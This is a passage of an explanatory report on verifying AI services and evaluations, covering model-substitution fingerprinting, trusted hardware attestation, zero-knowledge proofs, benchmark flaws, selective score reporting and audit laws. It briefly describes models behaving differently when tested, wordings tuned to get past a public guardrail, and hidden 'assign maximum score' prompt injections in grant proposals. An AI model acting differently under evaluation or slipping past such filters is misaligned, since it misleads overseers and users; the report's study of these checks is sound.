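| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason at length | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer version | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, its larger sibling | 1 |
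| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, its larger sibling | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A different version of the same model | 1 |

Only six of the 11 matches look like swaps for a weaker model. A reseller has little reason to give customers a larger model than they paid for, so some of the other matches may come from careless routing or mistakes by the tool.

Even the GPT-5 result is doubtful. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the two suspect services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of GLM-4-9B, solved 3% of the same problems, so it seems unlikely that GLM-4-9B was answering. More likely, the services used a stronger model that was missing from the tool's library, and the tool picked the closest entry. Model Equality Testing also distinguished both services from the official one, so they did differ from it in some way. Zhang and colleagues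 warn that a fingerprint supports a claim about the hidden model but does not prove it.

A correct fingerprint can also mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, yet it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers reduced its reasoning to save money. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount at all three, which suggests a common cause, but the tests could not identify it.

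To measure the error rates, the researchers set up six services of their own, three honest and three not. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. For a customer who thought there was a 10% chance of substitution, a pass on the second test should lower that to about 2%:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.187}{0.1 \times 0.187 + 0.9 \times 0.953} \approx 0.02$$

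This assumes that the provider is not trying to beat the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also considers providers that recognise test questions and send them to the advertised model, or that swap the model for only some requests. For the second case, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates a test that estimates the share of requests that went to another model. A provider can still serve the advertised model during an audit and change models the next day.

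Customers cannot rely on price either. Zhang and colleagues found no link between what a reseller charged and how much accuracy its service lost, though 24 cases are too few to rule one out. Some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages. Customers cannot tell who ran the test or when, so the badge is weaker evidence than a browser's padlock icon, which meant that the browser had just checked something.

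### A signed report from the processor

A trusted execution environment lets an honest provider show customers what it ran, so they don't have to infer it from the answers. The environment is a protected area of the processor, which typically encrypts that area's memory. A signed report identifies the program inside.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a chatbot that works this way on the messaging app Telegram. An AI agent, which is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks, writes the answers, and a safety filter known as a guardrail checks them. Both run on Amazon's servers in a protected area called a Nitro Enclave. If Nadia asks the chatbot a question, she can confirm that the filter ran:

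1. Before any of this, the developer publishes the code of a program that contains the filter and controls everything going into and out of the agent. Anyone can build this program and compute its hash.
2. Amazon's system loads the program into the protected area and records its hash, which engineers call a measurement. The developer then adds the agent, which stays private and is not part of the measurement.
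3. When Nadia's question arrives, the program runs the agent and the filter, then hashes the question and the final answer together.
4. Amazon's system puts both hashes into a report and signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to Amazon.
5. Nadia's software checks the signature, compares the measurement with the hash of the public program, and hashes her question and answer again to see whether they match the report.

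Producing the report takes about a tenth of a second, and checking it takes 5 milliseconds. The protected area slowed the chatbot's answers by 25% to 38% and needed a machine that cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as a basic one. The researchers simulated 210 attacks that altered the filter's code, the report or the answer, and the checks detected all of them.

Yet Nadia could not tell from the report which model had answered, because the agent sent its requests to GPT-5.1 over the internet, outside the protected area. The public code can show which service the program contacts and can make the program confirm that the service is genuine, but Nadia has to trust that service to run the right model. To prove which model answered, a provider would have to run the model itself in a protected area and include a hash of its weights in the report.

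### Everyone behind the report

Nadia doesn't have to trust the developer as much as before, but she now depends on several other people, most of whom she has never heard of.

| Who | What the user relies on them to do |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | Build hardware that isolates programs as promised, and keep the signing keys secret |
| Operator of the data centre | Keep intruders away from the machines |
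| Builder of the program | Turn the published code into the running program without adding anything |
| Code reviewers | Find flaws and back doors in the published code |
| Log keeper | Show everyone the same record of approved programs and reviews |
| App maker | Carry out the checks and report the result truthfully |

One company can fill several of these roles. In the Telegram demonstration, Amazon designs the protected area, signs the reports and runs the data centre, so the report protects Nadia if the developer is dishonest, but not if Amazon is.

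Reviewers matter because a hash identifies a program without showing whether it has a back door. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) therefore proposes that reviewers sign their findings and publish them in a transparency log. It describes existing practice as uneven. Intel had published well-documented code for one of its systems, which outsiders could use to rebuild the same program and compare hashes. AMD had published code with hardly any documentation. Amazon had released an outside audit of Nitro, but it did not guarantee that the designs the auditors saw were the ones in use.

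Hardware is harder to review than software, because nobody has a practical way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design. Apple has gone further than most with Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs some of its AI features on its own servers. It has published some of the security code and given researchers a way to run the software themselves. It also takes high-resolution images of the hardware during manufacture and has an outside party oversee checks at the data centres. An iPhone owner still has to trust Apple and its overseer to do this properly. Someone with physical access to the hardware may also be able to defeat its protections.

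### A safety filter that ran

Even if everyone listed in the table does their job, Nadia learns only that a particular filter ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues insist that developers should not advertise this as proof that an agent is safe.

In the paper's own tests, the filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in a standard collection. The attestation report would have been equally valid for the 46% the filter missed. A fact-checking filter caught 81% of false claims, but 29% of the claims it marked as false were true.

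Because the filter's code is public, a dishonest developer can also test wordings in private until some get past it, then build them into his agent. The researchers give the example of a financial news agent that presents valid proof of its filter alongside misleading advice. An agent that can run its own commands inside the protected area might bypass the filter, so they suggest limiting the private part to written instructions.

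One recommendation is that users ask for proof of a filter that specialists consider good, though most people will have to take the specialists' word for its quality.

### Mathematical proof and spot checks

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the chip maker. The provider would first publish a number that commits it to one set of weights. With each answer, it would send a proof that those weights produce that answer to the customer's question. The proof would not reveal the weights. Someone would still have to vouch that the published number corresponds to GPT-5's weights and not a cheaper model's.

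The obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. Jin, Zhang and colleagues report that the best existing systems need thousands of times as much as running the model. They cite earlier work in which the proof for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model took up to 15 minutes. At that rate, proving a 300-token answer would take 75 hours, and 13 billion parameters is small for a modern model.

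The AFTUNE system uses spot checks to reduce the computation needed for verification. A language model passes data through a long series of layers. AFTUNE divides these layers into blocks, hashes the data that passes between blocks, and sends the hashes to the customer. The customer can later pick a block at random. A protected processor then repeats that part of the calculation with the weights the provider has committed to and compares the results. The processor needs to hold only one block at a time, so it can check models too large for the protected memory of a single machine.

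The provider doesn't know in advance which answers the customer will check. If it swapped the model for 5% of its answers, and each check of a swapped answer exposed the swap, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one swap. The same reasoning applies to voters who check their ballots. However, the customer again has to trust the chip maker, and she learns about a bad answer only after receiving it.

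### Explaining the protection to 966 people

McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, tested whether a few sentences could explain trusted execution environments. Of the 966 American adults they surveyed in early 2024, about 7% already knew the term.

The first survey had 469 participants. They imagined joining a medical study and buying a smart home device, each of which would store their data in the cloud under this kind of protection. In some versions the data would help to develop an AI system. Everyone read one of 12 explanations, which the researchers had assembled from interchangeable sentences:

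- an opening that mentioned a protected area of the computer, or said that the technique works on an untrustworthy computer, or gave no detail
- a second sentence in technical terms ("confidentiality and integrity") or in plain ones (only authorised people can view or change the data)
- in half the versions, a third sentence saying that the protection works even when other software on the computer is malicious

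Participants then marked ten statements true or false, where guessing would get 50% right on average. They got 86.5% right on the five about what the protection does and 71.5% right on the five about its limits.

| Statement | Correct answer | Participants who were right |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the public can access your data | False | 96.7% |
| A hacker could reach your data through a bug in other software on the computer | False | 79.0% |
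| A member of the project team can access your data | True | 87.2% |
| The protection ensures a good result, such as a correct AI diagnosis | False | 61.1% |
| A member of the project team could steal your data and sell it | True | 57.2% |

Most people knew that the team could see their data, but many did not conclude that somebody on the team could sell it. McCall and colleagues point out that the explanations directly answered several of the questions about protection, whereas people had to infer the answers to the questions about limits. The higher score, 86.5%, could also reflect blind faith as well as understanding, because somebody who believed that the technology prevents every harm would have got all five questions about protection right and all five about limits wrong.

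Wording made some difference to how well people understood who had access to their data. The plain-language sentence about malicious software raised from 74.0% to 87.8% the share of people who knew that a malicious program on the same computer could not reach their data.

None of the explanations made people significantly more willing to take part or buy the device. Across the scenarios, 20% to 22% said they definitely would and another 50% to 56% said maybe.

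For the second survey, of 497 new people, the researchers added answers to common questions, such as how anyone knows that the protection is working. People who read these answers did better on some questions about what the technology does, but significantly worse on two questions about its limits. They were also much more likely to reject the statement that "we cannot be sure" the protection is configured correctly. The researchers scored rejecting it as correct, which it is for someone who already trusts the chip maker and everyone else in the chain, but a cautious person could reasonably have agreed with the statement.

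In this survey, 80.3% of people who had received some information about the technology said its use made them feel their data was at least somewhat safe, compared with 52.3% of those who had received none. Willingness to take part or buy hardly changed.

That may have been sensible. Many participants wanted to know who was on the research team, how long it would keep their data and whether anyone would sell it, and a trusted execution environment addresses none of these concerns. The name also put some people off, including one who distrusted the technology "especially with the words 'trusted environment'". McCall and colleagues conclude that experts should decide when to use the technology, and not choose it to win customers over.

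### Why other studies found more comfort

Musale and Lee found in 2023 that people who understood trusted execution environments were more comfortable letting smart home devices collect their data. McCall and colleagues attribute their different result mainly to method, since they asked about general willingness to share data and Musale and Lee asked about specific conditions for sharing it.

The earlier study's measure of understanding may also have contributed. According to McCall and colleagues, it used three true-or-false questions, all about what the technology does, including whether unauthorised people could alter the program or access the stored images. An optimist would tend to answer such questions correctly and also feel comfortable sharing data, even if neither caused the other.

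In another study, 35 people used a phone app in January 2023 to check whether a smart speaker's software was genuine. Eighteen of them had a version that explained each step, and eight of those could describe the process well afterwards, compared with two of the 17 who had the plain version. Several participants said the check made them trust the speaker more, and five said it could persuade them to buy one.

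The app then reported that a second speaker had been hacked. After a reset, the app showed a green screen, and 17 people said they would treat this speaker like any other. But the researchers had simulated the whole process, and the app had tested nothing. When they revealed this at the end, none of the participants said it changed their view of the check. They may have been judging the idea rather than this particular app, but a fake check had still restored their trust in a device they believed had been hacked.

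*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* reports a larger experiment, with 758 people in the final analysis. Each person rated six imaginary AI assistants that ran in protected hardware. The assistants differed in who had reviewed their code: nobody, the company's own staff, outside experts the company had authorised, or anyone who wanted to look. People were least comfortable when nobody had reviewed the code.

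Those who saw a short introductory video were most comfortable with the authorised experts. A second group saw a video about a minute longer, which said more about the technology's limits and the purpose of reviews, and had to answer harder questions. They preferred code that was open to everyone. The longer video also reduced the mistaken belief that reviewers could see users' personal data. Among those who explained their ratings, 18% of the first group believed this, but only 6% of the second.

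These participants could compare reviewed and unreviewed apps side by side, which probably made the differences easier to notice, whereas McCall's participants each saw a single explanation. The subject also differed. Most people have some idea why an outside inspector might be more honest than a company's own employee, even if they know nothing about processors. All the apps were imaginary, and the researchers told participants to regard every reviewer as an expert, so the results show which arrangements people find reassuring but not whether they could tell a careful review from a careless one.

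## Proving that an AI evaluation was run as reported

AI companies publish test scores with nearly every new model, and customers, journalists and regulators use them to judge what the model can do and how dangerous it might be. Outsiders seldom check the scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

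Repeating a test is often impossible because the company keeps the model's weights secret. An independent tester may also want to keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. Engineers have therefore proposed using protected hardware or zero-knowledge proofs to attest to the score.

### From secret questions to a signed score

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) at the University of Cambridge designed and prototyped such a system. A developer owns the model and an auditor owns the test, but neither has to reveal its secrets to the other. A later user such as Nadia can connect the score to the model that answers her.

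1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and on the program that will score the answers.
2. A protected area of a processor starts up from published software and creates a new pair of keys. It signs a report containing the software's hash and the public key, which the developer and the auditor both check before they send anything.
3. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the protected area can read them. The auditor does the same with the questions and the scoring program.
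4. The protected area decrypts and hashes what it received, then runs the test in a sandbox, a closed compartment that keeps either side's code from tampering with the process.
5. It signs a statement linking the hashes of the weights, the questions and the scoring program to one overall score, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
6. Later, another protected area serves the model to the public. It fetches the statement from the log, hashes the weights the developer has loaded, and stops if the hashes differ.
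7. Nadia's software sends an encrypted question. The answer comes back with a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the score.

If the auditor secretly drops the hardest questions, the hash of the test changes. Nadia's software can therefore compare hashes to confirm that two models took the same test, even though she cannot read the questions.

An optional step before the audit weakens this chain. Protected hardware may be too small to run the full model, so the developer can have the hardware quantise the weights and sign a statement that the quantised model came from the full one. The auditor then tests the quantised model while the public uses the full one, and the statement does not prove that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the quantised model answered 51.4% of a set of exam questions correctly. The full model answered 58.9% correctly, but it ran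 on a graphics processor and with a different limit on text length.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries and toxic replies. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours and cost $5.80 in the enclave, but take about eight minutes and cost $0.12 on the graphics processor, which makes the enclave 48 times as expensive. (The paper's summary gives an overhead of 21.7 times, which matches its figures for an ordinary processor without protection.) The protection itself only about doubled the cost. Most of the rest came from not using a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses one to cost as little as five times the normal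 price.

Users can benefit from steps 6 and 7 only if the company serving the model supports them. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, two large services for running models, do not offer customers attested answers, although both companies rent out protected hardware.

### A secret model meets a secret test

In *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues describe what they believe is the first test of this kind to use one organisation's secret model and another's secret questions. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a set that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI evaluation, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. The protected area included an Nvidia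 graphics processor, and the researchers, citing Nvidia, put the overhead below 5%.

Even encrypted questions could leak if the developer's own code copied them out of the protected area, so each side has to approve the other's code. That code may itself contain trade secrets, so the researchers let each side black out parts of it. Software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

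The trial did not fully achieve this. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, because some of it used proprietary components that would have taken too long to replace, but it accepted the arrangement. Google's services also signed and verified the hardware report, and outsiders cannot rebuild the exact operating system that ran. AVERI therefore still relied partly on Google for assurance that Google would not see the questions. Many of the researchers work at Google, though they describe these gaps openly. They do not report the model's score. They think the main obstacle is now the time people spend on contracts and code review, rather than computing power.

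### Proving a score without special hardware

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the developer publishes a hash of the model's weights and the model's answers to a public test, with a zero-knowledge proof that weights with that hash produced each answer. A customer can later challenge the provider, at random or when an answer looks doubtful, to prove that the same weights produced that answer.

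A further proof can hide the individual answers and reveal only the total. South and colleagues point out that an auditor who sees only the total cannot tell whether a face recognition system with a good overall score does much worse on faces that are not white or male.

For a language model with just 250,000 parameters, generating the proof for a single token took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte key. At that rate, a test with 100 one-token answers would take 77 hours to prove unless several machines shared the work. Checking each proof took less than three seconds. Later systems handle much larger models but still take minutes to prove each token.

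*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework that organises such proofs into a repeatable audit. In its example, a bank proves to an auditor that its approved model produced a credit risk score, without revealing the model. On a tiny model with 110 parameters, an ordinary calculation took 4.7 microseconds and the proof took 594 milliseconds, more than 100,000 times as long. Studies cited in the paper found that calculations on protected hardware take 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary ones.

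| | Protected hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|
| What can stay secret | Weights, questions and individual answers | Weights, and with extra proofs also questions and individual answers |
| Whom readers must trust | The chip maker, whoever verifies its reports, and the people who build and review the software | The people who design and build the proof system and, for some systems, those who ran a set-up ceremony |
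| Cost compared with an ordinary run | Under 5% extra (Trask and colleagues) to 48 times (Schnabl and colleagues) | Over 100,000 times for a tiny model (Scaramuzza and colleagues) |
| Link to the model in use | A signed report with each answer | A new proof for each answer the customer challenges |

Scaramuzza and colleagues write that zero-knowledge proofs shift trust rather than remove it. Their proofs cover the model the bank committed to, which may not be the one it runs for customers. They suggest attesting the running service as well, for instance with protected hardware. Using that hardware would again require trusting a chip maker. For language models, such hardware seems to be the only practical option at present.

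### What a correct score leaves open

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain the limits of such systems with a weather report. A trusted computer can prove that a program fetched the report from a particular website, but not that it is raining. In the same way, a perfectly attested score of 71% proves that certain weights, questions and scoring rules produced that number. It leaves open

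- whether the test measures the skill or danger that readers care about
- whether the model saw the questions during training
- whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it
- whether the company ran other tests and kept the results to itself

SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of programming ability, lost its value because of the first two problems. It contains 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. The model writes a fix for each, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed every problem, and the research organisation Epoch AI judged its error rate relatively low.

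OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%), which is at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. Some tests rejected any fix that did not use a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned. Others tested for features that the report had not asked for.

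These faults make scores too low, but exposure to the tasks during training makes them too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. On one, its written reasoning mentioned a detail that came from a later version of the software and was not in the bug report. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, which once put the error rate at 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

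A fix can also pass good tests and still be poor work. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review fixes that the benchmark had scored as correct. The maintainers would not have accepted many of these fixes.

Every hash and signature on an attested SWE-bench score could have been valid even though some of the tests were faulty. Attestation can still help keep test questions out of training data. The reserve questions in the Gemini trial were new to every model, and the protected hardware was meant to keep them that way. But OpenAI's engineers found the faulty SWE-bench tests by reading them. If a benchmark stays secret, outsiders can't do that and have to trust that somebody has checked it as carefully.

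Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars ran differently during emissions tests. A model could likewise respond differently to questions that look like an exam. Comparing hashes would not expose this, because the same weights would produce both behaviours. A company can also change the results without changing the weights. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded the software that gives models their tools and instructions for the benchmark. A score for one set of tools may therefore be a poor guide to a product that uses another.

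### The best of 20 honest scores

Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability 50%, and a company gives it 20 independent tests of 100 new questions each. Protected hardware signs every score, and every score is correct. The company then publishes only the highest score.

Scores on a test of this length typically vary by about 5 percentage points around the true rate. With p for the true rate, n for the number of questions and c for a factor that grows with the number of tests, the best score should be around

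$$p + c\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx 0.50 + 1.87 \times 0.05 \approx 0.59$$

With 20 tests, c is about 1.87. A single test has less than a 3% chance of producing a score of 60% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 44%. If a low score were the reassuring result, as on a test of dangerous knowledge, the company could instead publish a score of about 41%. Luck has less effect on longer tests. With 1,000 questions per test, the best of the 20 scores would be about 53%.

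Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking in which visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions in private and choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. These were different versions, so the best score probably reflected some real improvement as well as luck. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, and the team also submitted private versions to measure the effect. The researchers want the site to publish every score and not let companies withdraw any.

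### Registering a run before it starts

If a company ran a test 20 times and published only one score, registering each run in advance would expose the missing 19. Before each run, the company would add a signed entry to a transparency log, containing hashes of the weights, the questions and the scoring program, and a plan for interpreting the result. A reader who saw the published score of 59% could check the log and find 20 registered runs but only one result. If the company published all 20 scores, their average would probably be within about 2 points of the true score of 50%.

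A company might instead run 20 tests in private and register nothing until it got a good score. If readers accept only scores from tests registered beforehand, the company would then have to register and run a 21st test. If that test uses new questions, its expected score is still 50%, however lucky the best private run was. The rule fails if the company can practice on the same questions, so it works best when an independent auditor holds them.

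An attested audit would also need to be registered before the test, so that a missing result could be noticed. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues designed, the score reaches the log only after the test. Their design does not cover attacks that block communication, so a company that controls the machine could presumably cut its connection before an unwelcome score got out.

Carro, Burnell and colleagues note in *PREP-Eval* that most jurisdictions require drug companies to register the methods of clinical trials in advance, because results showing that a drug did not work used to go unreported. They found that recent reports from some of the largest AI developers gave very little information about whether the developers had run other benchmarks and left them out. Under their protocol, evaluators register a plan and explain any departure from it, so they can still correct mistakes they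 discover.

Registration also stops a company from deciding what a score means after seeing it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, requires a developer to state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also disclose whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

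An evaluation plan can even be registered before the model it will test is released. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered their methods on 25 March 2026, along with a rule for which future models would count, and then applied the methods to six models released later. They could not have chosen the methods to suit those models' results, because no results existed when they registered.

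Few evaluators seem to do any of this. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI conferences and journals do not require registration, and that registering can make projects longer and more stressful. The developer of a tool for timestamping such plans writes in a funding appeal on Manifund that Evaluation Cards found its registration field empty for all 635 benchmarks, though the Evaluation Cards software may have missed some plans.

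### Who explains the score

Trask and colleagues hope that attested evaluations will eventually have something like the browser's lock icon. That model is worrying because people misread the lock icon, and they could just as easily take a sign that a score is genuine to mean that the AI is safe.

A short explanation would probably mislead fewer people. In the Cambridge prototype, 2.4% of the 500 replies on one benchmark were toxic, so a label could read: "The model gave 12 toxic replies in 500 test conversations. The test did not cover dangerous advice." It could also state how many runs the company had registered and how many it had published. Software can fill in the numbers, but an expert has to decide which of the test's limits to mention.

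Evaluators are obvious candidates to explain their tests to readers. The AAIMES Network is an international network of government bodies that study AI evaluation. Its post *What information should AI evaluators share?* urges evaluators to publish enough for others to understand results and use them responsibly. But an evaluator may have reasons to please the company it tests, so readers also need explanations from people who did not run the test.

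Reuel and colleagues offer a partial solution, a website that traces each score to the exact part of the benchmark it came from and shows whether the developer or an outsider reported it. For example, it shows that one model's claimed 99.4% on "MATH" was for the advanced questions in one 500-question version. The site has separate views for researchers and policy readers. However, it can only display what evaluators recorded, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The team interviewed technical evaluators, engineers and policy staff about the site's design, but not members of the public.

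### Attesting a rejection

Someone who relies on an attested AI result may have much more at stake than a customer choosing a model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and the scoring guide secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them, but a rejected applicant wants to know whether the agency followed its own rules.

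In Bicakci's design, the agency first publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring guide and instructions. When a proposal arrives, software hashes the original file, removes hidden text and other invisible content, and hashes the cleaned version. This step is meant to catch applicants who hide commands such as "assign maximum score" in white letters. The model then scores the cleaned text inside protected hardware, which signs a dated record of the hashes and the model's full assessment. A human panel reads the assessment and makes the final decision.

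The applicant would probably not check this record herself. An appeal board or auditor could check it for her and confirm that the model had read her file rather than someone else's, that the agency had used the approved scoring guide, and that no official had changed the scores afterwards. Decisions can go wrong in each of these ways, and at present an applicant may be unable to rule them out.

Her main complaint is more likely to be that the decision was unfair. Bicakci stresses that a valid record does not show that the model is accurate or unbiased, or that the scoring guide rewards good research. The record also omits the human panel's reasons. The cleaning step could cause harm too, because it keeps only readable text and section headings. If a proposal's argument depended on a diagram, the diagram might never reach the model, yet every hash would match. Officials might then cite the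 valid record as proof that they had treated her properly.

An agency could misuse the system in the same way as the company with 20 test scores. A language model may score the same proposal differently each time, so an official could run it repeatedly and log only the assessment he preferred. To prevent this, the agency would have to register each run before it started. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own list of approved models and scoring guides, and would prefer that an independent body maintain it.

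## Audits and certificates for AI companies

Protected hardware can sign a test score, but much of what people want to know about an AI company is not a score. A regulator may ask whether staff could steal a model's weights, or whether managers overruled the safety team before a release. To find out, somebody has to read internal documents and question employees. An auditor who does this can sign her report digitally, but the report is worth little if the company kept important documents from her, if she didn't understand what she read, or if the company is her best customer and would drop her for criticising it.

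### What companies must let auditors check

In September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord with the White House, and in December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the other commitments. Each company will form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by the same date. By the end of January, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

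The pledges are voluntary, and there is no set date by which the auditors must finish. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December will have met the deadline before the auditor has examined anything. None of the pledges sets a date for publishing an audit report.

Under a law Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, Illinois will require annual audits of some AI developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law covers companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must hire an independent auditor who is competent in the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving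 it.

The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own published safety framework, a document that sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes this as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". A company that promises little can therefore pass more easily. But the law lists subjects that the framework must cover, and because the framework is public, outside specialists can at least point out if it is weak.

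The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, but it would go further for the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years. Each would also need an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate and whether the company follows them. The evaluator would report at least every six months to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not hide bad findings. The evaluator would also have to describe any limits the company placed on the evaluator's access. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

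Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent evaluators could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate, because they have to decide how many useful medicines would justify a small chance of a pandemic.

Anthropic has circulated a different draft among members of Congress. It would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company under review could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them.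 Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

| Scheme | Who hires the auditor | What the auditor judges | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | The company | Model safety, with no published test for passing | A roadmap for safety controls, but no promised audit report |
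| Illinois law (audits from 2028) | The company, subject to rules on independence | Whether the company followed its own framework | A summary and a redacted report every year |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | The company; for the largest developers, from licensed evaluators | Compliance, and for the largest developers also whether the safeguards are adequate | Summaries and redacted reports, at least every six months for the largest developers |
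| Anthropic's draft (being revised) | The company may pay an evaluator who certifies herself | Catastrophic risks from the company's models and practices | Neither Stanciuc nor Hashim mentions a public report |

Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on public disclosure and outside evaluation, so it might end the published reports that Illinois requires. The FRONTIER Act would override those laws too, but it has its own publication rules.

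Redactions may remove much of what a reader wants to know. The FRONTIER Act lets a company black out trade secrets, security details and its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are presumably the main subject of the report. The company must describe and justify each kind of redaction, and officials can ask the Commerce Department to review one that seems too broad. Members of the public cannot request a review, and have only the company's explanation of what it removed.

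### Assurance levels

A reader of a clean report also needs to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this. It defines auditing as checking a developer's practices and its safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote the paper with more than 30 other researchers. He runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit whose staff judged the answers in the Gemini trial.

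Level 1 is close to current practice, in which outside testers get brief, limited access. Level 4 would provide evidence strong enough to support an international treaty, even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call such deception the "Volkswagen problem" in an interview for the legal publication Lawfare. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its security and its internal use of models, because a model can do harm before any customer has access to it.

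A level would let the public compare how much confidence two audits' findings deserve without reading either audit. It would not show whether those findings were good or bad. A company could get a damning report at Level 3 and a favorable one at Level 1. If companies print the number on their websites, many people will probably mistake it for a safety grade.

AVERI's funding shows how hard it is to stay independent of the AI industry. The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage says these donors know about the industry's problems and want more accountability. He may well be right, and they gave as individuals, but a suspicious reader has only his word about their motives.

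### Who applies for a seal

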